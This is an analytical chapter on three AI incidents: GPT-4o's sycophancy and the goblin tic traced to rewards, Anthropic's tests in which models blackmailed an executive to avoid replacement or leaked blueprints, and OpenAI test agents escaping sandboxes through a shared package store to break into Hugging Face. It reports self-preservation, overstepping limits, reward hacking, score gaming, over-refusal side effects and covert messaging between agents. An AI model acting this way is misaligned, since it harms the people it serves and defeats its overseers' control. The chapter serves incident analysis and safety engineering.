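On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and users soon complained that ChatGPT had become far too agreeable. Researchers use the term sycophancy for telling people what they want to hear, even when it is false or bad for them. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* repeats an example from Bloomberg, in which a user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations celebrating hunger and dizziness, and ChatGPT supplied them.

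OpenAI monitored the update over the weekend and concluded by Sunday that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first account of the incident, says that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, so the update reached a great many of them within a few days.

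The hazard was a model that endorsed whatever its user proposed. That does little harm to someone choosing a paint colour, but it could be dangerous for someone who wants to stop taking their medication.

### Changes that looked good separately

OpenAI trains each update partly through reinforcement learning, using several reward signals. These measure, for example, whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The weight of each signal shapes how the model behaves. Engineers test many small changes separately, combine them into one model, and evaluate that model before launch.

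The April update combined several changes, including changes to ChatGPT's use of feedback, its memory of earlier conversations and how recent its data was. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. The feedback change added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under ChatGPT's answers. This was reasonable, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but people also tend to approve of answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Neither account explains what the primary signal measures.

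An invented example shows how this could happen. Suppose the primary signal scores an honest reply 8 out of 10 and a flattering one 6, while a signal for user approval scores them 5 and 9. Two separate changes each move a fifth of the total weight from the primary signal to user approval.

| Version | Weight on user approval | Honest reply | Flattering reply |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before the changes | 0% | 8.0 | 6.0 |
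| Either change alone | 20% | 7.4 | 6.6 |
| Both changes | 40% | 6.8 | 7.2 |

Each change passes when engineers test it alone, because the honest reply still gets a higher reward than the flattering one. With both changes in place, the flattering reply gets the higher reward, so training pushes the model towards it. Changes to memory or data wouldn't affect the reward this simply, but small effects in the same direction can still add up.

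An FMEA would probably miss the problem. It would have one row for the thumbs reward and another for the next change, and both would list the primary signal as the check on flattery. Each row could be accurate, but no row would cover the two changes weakening that check together. A fault tree can combine causes, but its gates treat each cause as either present or absent, whereas here the outcome depends on how much weight each signal gets.

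### How firmly OpenAI established the cause

The best evidence is that ChatGPT's answers became more balanced once OpenAI restored the earlier version, so the update as a whole was very likely responsible. OpenAI inferred which changes within the update were to blame. It called its explanation an "early assessment" and said only that user feedback had "likely" amplified the shift. It had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence of a broad effect. OpenAI could have tested which changes mattered by retraining the model several times, leaving out a different change each time, but neither account reports such an experiment.

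Outside research makes the explanation plausible but doesn't confirm it. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) shows mathematically that reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) increases sycophancy when sycophantic answers are overrepresented among the highest-scoring answers the model already gives. A developer can check for this before training by sampling answers from the model and seeing which ones the reward scores highest.

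*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) challenges the common view that training on people's preferences is the main source of sycophancy. The researchers tested three small open models after each stage of training, using three measures of sycophancy. After fine-tuning but before preference training, the models already had at least 92% of the sycophancy score they would have after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. However, larger models that had themselves been through preference training wrote much of the fine-tuning data.

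These results don't contradict OpenAI's account, which explains why one version of GPT-4o was more sycophantic than the last, not where the tendency first came from. In the preference data for all three models, the preferred answers also leaned further towards sycophancy than the rejected ones, as measured by the models' internal activity. If the results hold for larger models, removing the thumbs reward would only undo the increase, and OpenAI would also have to look at its fine-tuning data to reduce the remaining sycophancy.

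### The checks before launch

OpenAI evaluated the combined model in four main ways, any of which might have caught the problem.

| Check | Result | Why it missed the flattery |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tests on fixed sets of prompts | Generally good | None of the release tests measured sycophancy |
| Safety tests | No reason to block the launch | They dealt mostly with malicious users |
| Hands-on testing by experts | Some said the model "felt" slightly off | Some were more worried about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy |
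| A/B test, which gives the new version to a small number of users | Those users seemed to like it | People can like flattery |

The A/B test was also weak because OpenAI's usual measures for such tests include thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same data that the new reward used. A model trained to earn approval will tend to do well on a test that counts approval, whether or not its advice is good. The reward and the test were therefore open to a common-cause failure.

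OpenAI had identified sycophancy as a hazard and set a requirement against it, but had no test for it. Staff had discussed sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for how models should behave, discouraged it. Researchers at the company were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on ChatGPT, but their work had not become part of the release process.

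That left the testers' unease as the only warning, and OpenAI had to weigh it against good test results and happy users. It decided to launch the update, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

### Requirements after the rollback

OpenAI promised several changes to its release process:

- Behaviour problems, including deception, unreliability and personality, can block a launch, even if the evidence is only a tester's judgement and the A/B results look good.
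- The release process includes tests for sycophancy.
- Hands-on testing counts for more in the final decision.
- Some updates go to volunteers for an early "alpha" test.
- OpenAI announces even subtle updates and explains their known limitations.

Only some of these are testable. An outsider can check whether OpenAI publishes a sycophancy score, but can't tell how much a tester's opinion counted in a meeting. OpenAI also didn't say what score would stop a launch. A rule that behaviour problems can block a launch still lets the people in the meeting decide that a particular problem shouldn't.

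The company had also said in its first account that it would revise how it used feedback to give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction. This change comes closest to addressing the suspected cause, but long-term satisfaction is harder to measure than a thumbs-up because the effects of bad advice may take months to appear.

### Sycophancy scores since then

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (August 2025) shows that the company had started measuring sycophancy. On a fixed set of conversations, the latest GPT-4o scored 0.145 (lower is better), while GPT-5's fast model scored 0.052 and its reasoning model 0.040. In early tests on real traffic, the fast model was sycophantic 69% less often than GPT-4o with free users and 75% less often with paying users. The real-traffic figures are more convincing because nobody chose those conversations for the test, although OpenAI called them preliminary.

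However, the system card gives no pass mark, so it doesn't show whether a bad score would have blocked the launch. The improvement is also hard to interpret, because OpenAI had used a sycophancy score as a reward during training. *GPT-5s Are Alive* accepts that less obvious flattery is a large improvement in the short term, but warns that training against a particular behaviour may teach a model to hide it better. Users are less able to resist flattery they don't notice.

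In October 2025 OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* introduced tests for emotional reliance, so at least one topic that was limited to research in April became part of the company's published safety evaluations.

Independent tests support the claim that GPT-5 improved, but also show that some sycophancy remained. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) found that GPT-5 pushed back more and flattered less than GPT-4o in the ChatGPT interface, but still averaged nearly one sycophantic behaviour per turn. The paper also compared its October 2025 results for the version of GPT-5 that OpenAI sells to developers with another group's results for the same version from August. Bad behaviours outnumbered good ones by about ten to one in August, and the ratio had roughly reversed by October. A sycophancy score can therefore go out of date within two months, even if the model's name stays the same.

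Models are more likely to give in to a user as a conversation gets longer. *SPINE* (Tang, Wei et al., 2026) used a second language model to play a user who was confidently wrong about a fact and kept arguing for up to 25 turns. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra had given in on 25% of the questions within five turns and on 65% by the end, yet it was the most resistant of the four commercial models tested. Someone with a delusion might argue for that long, though few other people would.

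Sycophancy also varies with the subject of the conversation. In *Beyond the Sycophancy Score*, Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026) put pressure on eight models, including GPT-5.6 Luna, with their reasoning switched off. By the end of the four-turn conversations, the models had given up well-established facts in 1.3% of cases but endorsed users' personal choices in 77.0%. Supporting someone's choice isn't always wrong, but GPT-4o's worst behaviour was of this kind. A release test of short factual questions would give a model a good score and reveal little about whether it encourages people to act on impulse.

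*FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models in conversations with five user messages each. GPT-6 Astra was sycophantic in 27.4% of the scenarios, near the low end of the eight models' range of 26.2% to 64.4%. The scenarios were deliberately difficult, so the rates don't show how often models are sycophantic in ordinary use.

A system prompt that told GPT-6 Astra to put accuracy first cut its sycophancy rate by almost nine-tenths, to 3.1%, although OpenAI had written in the GPT-5 system card that system prompts have less effect than further training. The prompt also made the model colder. In separate scenarios about acknowledging users' feelings and respecting their choices, failures rose from 0.9% to 15.5%. As with the pedestrian detector, reducing one kind of error increased another, and a company that measured only sycophancy would have seen only the improvement.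 A third prompt, which asked for both warmth and accuracy, lowered sycophancy to 8.2% without making the model colder, but Pulipaka and colleagues had tuned it against their own scoring rules. They ask developers not to use their test as a reward, because a model could learn to satisfy the test's automatic judge without becoming more honest.

### Goblins

OpenAI later traced a more trivial habit, ChatGPT's overuse of the word "goblin", to a reward, with better evidence. *Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, 2026) begins in November 2025, when users complained that the new GPT-5.1 was overfamiliar. OpenAI started looking for verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins asked colleagues to include them. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%, but nobody was very alarmed.

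The creatures became more common with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI found a pattern. Users could choose a personality for ChatGPT, and the one called "Nerdy" produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the goblin mentions, nearly 80 times as many per response as the rest of ChatGPT. This alone didn't prove that training was the cause, because the Nerdy system prompt asked for playful language, and people who choose a nerdy chatbot may talk more about fantasy games.

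OpenAI therefore used Codex, its coding agent, to compare answers in the training records to the same tasks with and without the words "goblin" or "gremlin". The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style scored the answers containing those words higher in 76.2% of the datasets. This comparison is much like the check that follows from the mathematics of RLHF, and it links a particular reward to a particular output. OpenAI published nothing comparable for GPT-4o's flattery.

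The reward applied only when the model had the Nerdy prompt, but goblins also appeared in its responses without that prompt. OpenAI tracked how often they appeared with and without the prompt during training and found that both rates rose by nearly the same proportion. It concluded that the habit had spread from the Nerdy training to the rest of the model's behaviour. This is a reasonable inference, but something else in the training could have raised both rates. OpenAI doesn't report a stronger test, such as training the model twice, once with the Nerdy reward and once without.

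OpenAI also thinks the habit reinforced itself. Developers often reuse a model's answers as fine-tuning examples, so an answer that earned a high reward partly because it mentioned a goblin can help teach the next model to mention goblins. OpenAI found many references to goblins in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, and a suspicious number to raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, though most references to frogs were legitimate.

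OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward that favoured mentions of creatures, and filtered creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.4 mentioned goblins less often once the personality was gone. But GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, and it used creature words even more than GPT-5.4, although it never had a Nerdy personality.

Employees noticed the goblins as soon as they began testing GPT-5.5 in Codex, so hands-on testing caught the problem this time. By then it was too late to change the training, so OpenAI added an instruction to Codex instead. PC Gamer's *After days of speculation over hard-coded anti-goblin bias from OpenAI* reports that the instruction barred the model from mentioning goblins, pigeons or other creatures unless they were clearly relevant. The instruction hides the habit without removing it from the model's weights,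 and OpenAI published a command that deletes the instruction for users who want the goblins back. OpenAI has not yet published how often goblins appear in the output of a model trained entirely after it removed the reward and filtered the data, so there has been no public test of whether those changes worked.

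## Claude and blackmail: tracing a failure to gaps in training

OpenAI traced ChatGPT's goblins to a reward it had added. When Anthropic found that its Claude models sometimes resorted to blackmail in tests, it also suspected a bad reward, but concluded that the main cause was a gap in the training. Anthropic also compared several fixes, one of which almost eliminated the blackmail in the original test but did little to improve Claude's behaviour elsewhere.

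### Sixteen models at invented companies

In June 2025 Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* described tests of 16 models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and other developers. In the best-known scenario, the model plays "Alex", an agent that reads a company's email and can send messages without anyone's approval. Its system prompt gives it the goal of serving American interests. Alex learns from the emails that the company is moving in a more global direction, that an executive called Kyle will replace Alex later that day with a system that shares the new outlook, and that Kyle is having an affair.

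Nobody asked the models to blackmail anyone, but Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash each resorted to blackmail in 96 of 100 runs. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta did so in 80 runs each, GPT-4o in 15, and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick in none.

Anthropic then varied the threat of replacement and the conflict of goals separately. In a second scenario, the model could leak a military contractor's blueprints to a rival that shared the model's goal.

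| Pressure on the model | Harmful act | Claude Opus 4 | GPT-4.1 | Llama 4 Maverick |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Replacement and goal conflict | Blackmail | 96% | 80% | 0% |
| Replacement only | Blackmail | 86% | 0% | 0% |
| Goal conflict only | Leak | 57% | 99% | 44% |
| Neither | Blackmail or leak | 0% | 0% | One leak in 100 runs |

The last row matters most for tracing the failure because it shows that the pressures triggered the behaviour. With neither pressure, the models had the same opportunities but almost never took them. A low blackmail rate is also a poor guide to other harmful acts, since Llama 4 Maverick never blackmailed Kyle but leaked the blueprints in 44% of runs.

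Forbidding the behavior in the system prompt helped only partly. Anthropic added instructions not to use personal affairs as leverage or disclose confidential information. With both pressures present, Claude Opus 4's blackmail rate fell from 96% to 37%, and its leak rate from 96% to 75%.

### Was the test too contrived?

Anthropic designed the scenario so that blackmail looked like the only option. Employees had already failed to change Kyle's mind, the chief executive could not be reached, and Kyle's likely successors agreed with him. Anthropic also revised the prompts repeatedly to make two of its own models more likely to misbehave. It acknowledged that putting so many important facts close together may have suggested to the model that it was meant to use the affair. Anthropic knew of no such case in real use.

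*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) criticises research on AI "scheming", the covert pursuit of goals that people didn't intend. It compares this work with attempts in the 1970s to teach apes language, when researchers relied too much on anecdotes and were too ready to see human traits in the animals. The warning about human traits is more relevant to the blackmail experiment than the one about anecdotes. Anthropic counted results and ran a control, but it couldn't tell how much of the blackmail came from a desire for self-preservation and how much from bad reasoning or suspicion of the set-up.

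Other critics thought the scenario was so obviously fake that the result meant nothing. The blogger thezvi, in *Tales of Agentic Misalignment*, replied that many real events would look fake by the same standard. There is also some evidence against the critics. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed Kyle in 55% of the runs in which it stated that the situation was real, but in only 6.5% of those in which it stated that the situation was a test.

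An FMEA can accommodate both sides. The experiment established a failure mode and some of its triggers, which justifies a row in the table. But it can't supply the occurrence score, because 96% is the rate in a scenario that Anthropic tuned to produce blackmail. The rate for agents in real offices is unknown and presumably far lower.

### Three possible causes

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, describe how Anthropic looked for the cause. They started with three possibilities:

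- The training meant to make Claude helpful and harmless had accidentally encouraged the behaviour.
- Other training, such as training for particular skills, had a bad side effect.
- The safety training had a gap, and Claude fell back on what it had learned in pretraining.

They now think the gap was largely responsible. When Anthropic trained Claude 4, nearly all its safety data was ordinary chats without tools. This had been good enough while people mostly used models to chat, but Alex acts through an email account. Kutasov and colleagues think Claude treated the unfamiliar prompt as the start of a dramatic story and behaved as it expected an AI in such a story to behave. This is close to what the critics were saying, but the failure is still dangerous, because an agent with a real email account would still send the threat.

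Several experiments support this explanation. In a scenario about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved significantly more often when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. The safety training was apparently tied in part to a character called Claude and had less effect when the model played someone else.

Another experiment added a step between pretraining and safety training. The researchers trained a model on 14 million tokens (word fragments) of fiction about well-behaved AIs, then gave it the same fine-tuning as a comparison model. The stories weren't about blackmail, but this model misbehaved significantly less in the tests.

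To check whether training had encouraged blackmail, Anthropic ran a smaller version of its alignment training on a smaller model. *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter account of the same work, reports that misbehaviour fell slightly and then levelled off early. If the rewards had encouraged it, the rate should have risen. This is good evidence against the first explanation but weaker evidence against the second, because the run concentrated on alignment data rather than on skills such as coding.

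In the most direct test of the gap, the researchers filled part of it by adding tool descriptions and more varied system prompts to existing chat exercises, leaving the users' requests unchanged. The model never needed the tools, yet its scores on the misbehaviour tests improved faster. The effect was significant but small, and the experiment can't separate the effect of the tools from that of the new prompts. The case for a gap is stronger than OpenAI's published case about GPT-4o's flattery, but a fix that works doesn't prove what caused the failure, because stories about good AIs might offset a bad habit whatever its origin.

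### What each repair achieved

To compare repairs, Kutasov and colleagues used honeypots, which are scenarios that tempt a model to misbehave. The table gives Claude Sonnet 4's average rate of misbehaviour across three of them: blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

| Added training | Tokens | Misbehaviour |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | – | 22% |
| Scenarios like the test, with the right action | 30 million | 15% |
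| Scenarios like the test, with the right action and ethical reasons | About 30 million | 3% |
| More of the same | 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to users who face an ethical dilemma | 3 million | About 1% |

As a first fix, the researchers generated scenarios with the same structure as the honeypots and trained on about 10,000 transcripts in which the model did not misbehave. This reduced misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%.

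They then produced new answers using an extra system prompt instructing the model to think carefully about its role, be open and respect society's rules. They trained the model on these answers without the extra prompt. The new answers discussed the ethics of the situation more often than the earlier ones, which might just ignore the chance to cheat. Misbehaviour fell to 3%, so the reasons in the examples seem to have mattered more than the actions.

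The advice data was quite different from the test, because the user faces the dilemma and the model only has to discuss it. In one example, a security architect for a power grid wants to let automatic defences disrupt more of the network without human approval, because attacks now move faster than staff can respond. Claude declines to pick a threshold and suggests ways to speed up approval without removing it.

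With 3 million tokens of such conversations, the model did as well as with 85 million tokens of scenarios like the test. The quality of the answers was crucial. Claude had rewritten each one to fit its constitution, Anthropic's description of how Claude should think and behave, and when the researchers skipped that step the rate was 19%. (The introduction to the work gives the rate with the full advice data as zero, but these later figures imply about 1%.)

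The difference was larger on a held-out test, which covers material unlike the training examples. The test was an older version of Anthropic's automated alignment assessment, which looks for many kinds of misbehaviour. Training on scenarios like the honeypots did not reduce misbehaviour on this test, while the model trained on advice had the best overall score.

Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AIs. In the best case, this cut blackmail from 65% to 19%. The 19% isn't directly comparable to the 1%, because the starting model was different and the 19% covers only blackmail. The training also improved results on a lighter version of the alignment assessment, and the benefit lasted through later reinforcement learning.

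### A perfect score on the original test

According to Anthropic, every Claude model since Claude Haiku 4.5 has scored perfectly on the blackmail test. But Anthropic had trained Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios like the test. Sonnet 4.5 almost never blackmailed anyone, yet in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 and later models, which did not have that training.

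Kutasov and colleagues point out that such training makes misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much in general. The blackmail test was useful because it revealed a wider problem. After training on the test, a developer can no longer rely on it to reveal that problem, even though most of the problem remains.

The perfect scores of Opus 4.5 and its successors are better evidence, though still limited. Anthropic compared many sets of training data by the honeypot scores of the models trained on them, so the test influenced the training even though its scenarios weren't in the data. Newer models may also recognise the blackmail test from descriptions in their training data, so Kutasov and colleagues experimented on models whose pretraining predated its publication. Models can also misbehave in many ways the test doesn't cover. A later post from Anthropic describes four further kinds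 of failure in simulated deployments, such as an agent altering records or hiding a code change.

### Automated researchers

Finding the advice data took people many rounds of trial and error. Anthropic has since tried to automate this kind of search. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) describes an agent that reduced sycophancy, political bias and one type of jailbreak (a prompt that gets round a model's safety training). *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) covers ten failures: sycophancy, jailbreaks, prompt injection, power seeking, deception, hallucination, social bias, privacy violations, reward hacking and concealing uncertainty. The August 2026 version was titled *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*.

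For each failure, five agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research and the other agents' results, then proposed a training method and described it in a short paper before seeing how well it worked. After a monitor approved the code, the agent trained a small open model for about half an hour, and a separate program scored the result. The agents knew which benchmarks were used for scoring but never saw the test questions, and they couldn't train the small model on a stronger model's answers.

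The score measures how much of the gap to a perfect result a method closes. If a model's score on a benchmark rises from 0.6 to 0.9, the method has closed 0.3 of the 0.4 gap, or 75%. Chen and colleagues combined the results from three to five benchmarks using the geometric mean, which drops sharply when a method does poorly on one of them. Closing 80%, 80% and 10% of three gaps gives a score of 40%, while an ordinary average would be 57%.

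Anthropic reports that the best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap. For all ten failures, the top method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had not known about. The methods chosen for further testing worked on larger models too, and nearly always improved behaviour in Petri, a tool in which another AI model invents situations to provoke misbehaviour.

Using several benchmarks was essential. When Chen and colleagues scored a team on only one test of prompt injection (hidden instructions in material that a model reads), its best method closed 71% of that gap. On two other prompt-injection benchmarks, it closed 2% and −12%, the negative figure meaning that the model got worse. In a similar experiment on jailbreaks, gains on one benchmark hardly carried over to others. Some methods scored well by making the model refuse almost everything. In the worst case, it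 complied with only 6% of harmless requests.

A higher score also didn't always mean a better repair. On deception, a method from the middle of the leaderboard did about as well in Petri as the winner. Some agents tried to get a high score by luck or cheating. The monitors caught 39 such attempts among 1,601 methods, and most of them involved resubmitting an unchanged model in the hope of a better score. None of the methods that Chen and colleagues reported came from a confirmed attempt.

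### The comparison with 28 researchers

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 human researchers, covering seven of the ten failures. Each researcher had at least a year's experience in technical AI safety and had written a paper on one or more of the ten failures. They could spend up to eight hours on each idea. The best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, and took 6.4 hours on average to do so.

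Anthropic doesn't treat this as a direct comparison, because the researchers submitted their ideas without seeing any results and couldn't revise them, while the agents learned from every attempt. The agents' best score was the highest of roughly 150 noisy scores, so it probably includes some luck. For three of the seven failures, no human idea both preserved the model's abilities and scored above zero. The researchers might have fixed some of those ideas after seeing the results once.

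The difference looks especially large in Anthropic's figures for deception, where automated methods closed 85% of the gap and human ideas closed 20%, but the 20% is the average of six researchers' ideas. The best automated method was only 20% better than the best human one, and both trained the model towards its own honest answers. Chen and colleagues think the result supports a division of labour in which people choose the benchmarks, agents search for promising methods, and people refine those methods. The agents cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a researcher.

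This division still leaves people with the hard part. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that automated research could look convincing while containing serious errors that neither people nor agents notice. Chen and colleagues reduced this risk by choosing failures that already had benchmarks. They also had Claude Sonnet 5 repair an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8. Sonnet 5's repair closed 65% of the gap using about 2,400 training examples, while the released Opus 4.8 had closed 72%. The 65% comes from the same kind of audit that guided the search, so it is weaker evidence than a held-out test.

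### What a training requirement should contain

These results suggest that a requirement on training needs four parts. The wording and limits below are invented, for an agent that handles email.

| Part | Too weak | Testable |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Behaviour | The model is aligned | The model doesn't threaten people, leak confidential data or sabotage work to keep its role or reach its goal |
| Range of situations | The blackmail scenario | Chat and tool use, under any name, with and without a goal conflict or a threat of replacement |
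| Held-out test | The rate falls on our test | No failures in 300 scenarios that nobody used for training or for choosing a method |
| Abilities to preserve | No significant loss | Instruction-following falls by at most 3 percentage points, and the model still answers legitimate emails |

The behaviour has to be broader than the observed symptom, or the developer may fix blackmail but not leaking. It also has to be specific enough for two people reading the same transcript to agree on whether the model failed.

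Once a developer has studied a failure in the held-out scenarios and changed the training in response, those scenarios have become development data, and the next version of the model needs to be tested on new ones.

"No significant loss" is too weak a standard because a small test can miss a large loss. Chen and colleagues rejected methods that clearly damaged a model's general knowledge, maths or ability to follow instructions. But their instruction test had only 200 prompts, so it usually detected only drops larger than 11 to 13 percentage points. Scores on that test fell for all ten reported methods, by 9.5 to 12 points in five cases. Any one of these drops could be noise, but a fall in all ten probably isn't. Detecting a 3-point drop would take about 16 times as many prompts, or 3,200, because uncertainty shrinks with the square root of the number of prompts.

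A requirement in this form lets the developer use advice, stories or anything else that passes, but it doesn't guarantee that a suitable method exists. Kutasov and colleagues, for example, don't claim that their methods would prevent reward hacking in training that encourages it. Nobody can write a requirement about a behaviour until someone discovers it, and Anthropic found the blackmail only through stress tests that it chose to run.

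## The OpenAI–Hugging Face intrusion: from incident to requirements

In July 2026, agents in a test at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a real company, unlike the fictional one in Anthropic's blackmail test. Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. Two accounts came out on 26 August. OpenAI's technical report describes the intrusion and its causes in training. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), conducted on behalf of the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research, examines what the agents did and wrote.

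### The test and its shared service

The test, ExploitGym, measures how well a model can attack software. Each of its 898 tasks identifies a weakness in a program, which the agent has to use to retrieve a piece of data called a flag. To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI tested them without the safeguards that its customers' versions have.

During the test, each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer with no direct internet access, and OpenAI intended the agents to have no contact with each other. Because agents sometimes need to install software packages, OpenAI let the sandboxes reach Artifactory, a package store on its own network that could fetch packages from the internet. Many agents used this store with the same login, so it connected sandboxes that were otherwise separate.

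Wijk and colleagues estimate that about 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model, which OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent and did not intend to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available.

### Three warnings before the intrusion

The trouble began in training, two months before the intrusion.

| Date (2026) | What happened | OpenAI's response |
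| --- | --- | --- |
| 8 May | An agent gets a spreadsheet task that depends on online files it can't reach, and tries to get round the block | None reported |
| 12 May | Another agent leaves a note in the package store, asking other agents for a missing file | None reported |
| Late May | Agents use the store to reach the internet | An internal team notices, but training continues |
| 27 June | A security tool flags suspicious network activity | Responders trace it to an ExploitGym run, and on-call staff advise that the run need not stop |
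| 4–5 July | Heavy use by agents makes the store crash | OpenAI finds that agents have administrator access, rebuilds the store and resumes testing on 7 July |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again and start a new message board | None until 19 July |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | None until 19 July |
| 19–20 July | A security tool flags unusual activity by agents | OpenAI stops the test, connects it with the intrusion and tells Hugging Face |

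Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as warnings that OpenAI missed and failed to act on, which are different problems. On 27 June the alert worked, and the responders saw that agents were using the store as a message board, but they let the run continue. Better detection would not have changed that decision.

According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), one team had seen the message board in May and another in June, but the leaders who handled the crash on 5 July did not know about it or understand why it mattered. A hazard log entry for "agents in separate sandboxes can communicate", with an assigned owner, would have given the July responders a reason to ask what the agents were doing in the store.

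Instead, OpenAI repaired the store by removing the shared login from new runs and blocking the route the agents had used. The next three attempts to reach outside addresses failed, so the repair would have passed a simple test. But less than two days after the rebuild, agents got out through a different weakness. AECL made much the same mistake with the Therac-25's microswitches.

Once inside Hugging Face, the agents ran commands on 41 of its servers and downloaded four private code repositories. In under 13 hours, they went from controlling part of one server to having administrator-level access across several groups of servers. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible.

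None of OpenAI's safeguards ended the attack either. Many of the agents, including the main coordinators, stopped running at about 01:30 on 12 July, and Wijk and colleagues could not find out why. Hugging Face locked out the rest the next day.

### What training had rewarded

To look for causes, OpenAI searched its training records, including the models' chains of thought (the text a model writes as it works through a problem). It found cases where agents had earned rewards for bypassing the limits of their tasks.

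In one task, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It got access to the original, copied it and received a high reward. In another task, an agent had to publish a post with a particular "updated" time, but the website gave it no way to set the time. The agent gained control of parts of the computer that the task didn't involve, changed the time and also earned a reward. Both scores measured only whether the result was right, not how the agent got it.

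This probing became more common during a training run that contributed to the internal research model. Agents sent each other unauthorised messages about as often as before, but serious ones, such as those sharing data, increased sharply. OpenAI thinks the habit spread from legitimate training in which agents use an official tool to work together. ChatGPT's habit of mentioning goblins had spread similarly from one personality to its other responses.

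The gap in the sandbox was also a cause in its own right. The agents that built the July message board ran on a model that OpenAI had trained while the first board and the route to the internet were open. An undetected gap in a training environment can therefore do lasting damage, because the model may learn to use such gaps and look for them elsewhere, and closing the original gap doesn't undo that learning.

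This is better evidence than OpenAI published about GPT-4o's flattery, because it includes specific rewarded actions and a trend over time. It still doesn't show how much the rewards contributed to what happened in July. OpenAI says only that they "may have contributed", and it has not reported training the same model without them.

### Tasks that no model had solved

The tasks made agents more likely to probe. OpenAI's models had never correctly answered 198 of the 898 tasks (22%), yet these unsolved tasks made up 93% of those that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one.

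Persistence made this worse, because an agent that works for days has more time to find a way out of its sandbox than one that gives up after an hour. Agents with larger reasoning budgets were more likely to find the board and join in, and OpenAI had given some of them far larger budgets than customers can use. However, the figures can't separate the effect of persistence from that of difficulty, because agents on unsolved tasks also tend to keep going for longer.

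According to Wijk and colleagues, ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30–40% of its target programs can't be attacked through the intended weakness. If the same share applies to the tasks, at least 269 had no intended solution, yet OpenAI's models had produced correct answers to at least 71 of those. The models may already have cheated on some of these, since OpenAI's scorer checked only whether the flag was right. The developers' estimate could also be too high. Either way, a test with many impossible tasks and a lenient scorer is a doubtful measure of ability.

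### A fault tree with three branches

Neither investigation drew a fault tree. The one below is a reconstruction from their findings, and its top event is that agents in a test break into another company's systems. Three things had to be true at once, so A, B and C meet at an AND gate:

- A: Agents leave the scope of their task. They see no way to pass as intended, AND training has rewarded probing, AND they have the budget to keep trying.
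- B: A shared service offers a way out. The sandboxes can reach a service with internet access, AND the service has a weakness, AND no second barrier stops the traffic.
- C: Early warnings don't stop the run. The sighting in May, AND the alert of 27 June, AND the crash of 4–5 July all fail to bring about a lasting stop.

Cutting any one branch would have prevented the top event. The remedies differ in how surely they would have done so.

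| Single remedy | Branch | Would it have been enough? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Leave out the 198 unsolved tasks | A | Perhaps; 7% of the tasks on the board were ones that a model had solved |
| Stop rewarding probing in training | A | Unknown, because nobody has retrained the model to check |
| Give the sandboxes no service with internet access | B | Yes for this route, though agents might have found another |
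| Stop the run of 27 June | C | No, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face came from runs that started on or after 7 July |
| Stop all such runs until someone explains the agents' behaviour | C | Yes, if staff had kept to it |

The fourth row shows why a requirement for stopping a run also needs a condition for restarting it. OpenAI paused some tests after the crash but resumed them once it had repaired the package store, without understanding why agents had been in it.

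The three branches aren't independent, though, because a more capable and persistent model is more likely both to leave its task and to find a weakness in the shared service. This makes the model a source of common-cause failure.

On 19 July, agents also gained administrator access to a group of OpenAI's own research computers. That access could have done serious damage without involving another company, so it would need a separate tree.

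### Answers, the scorer or the organisation?

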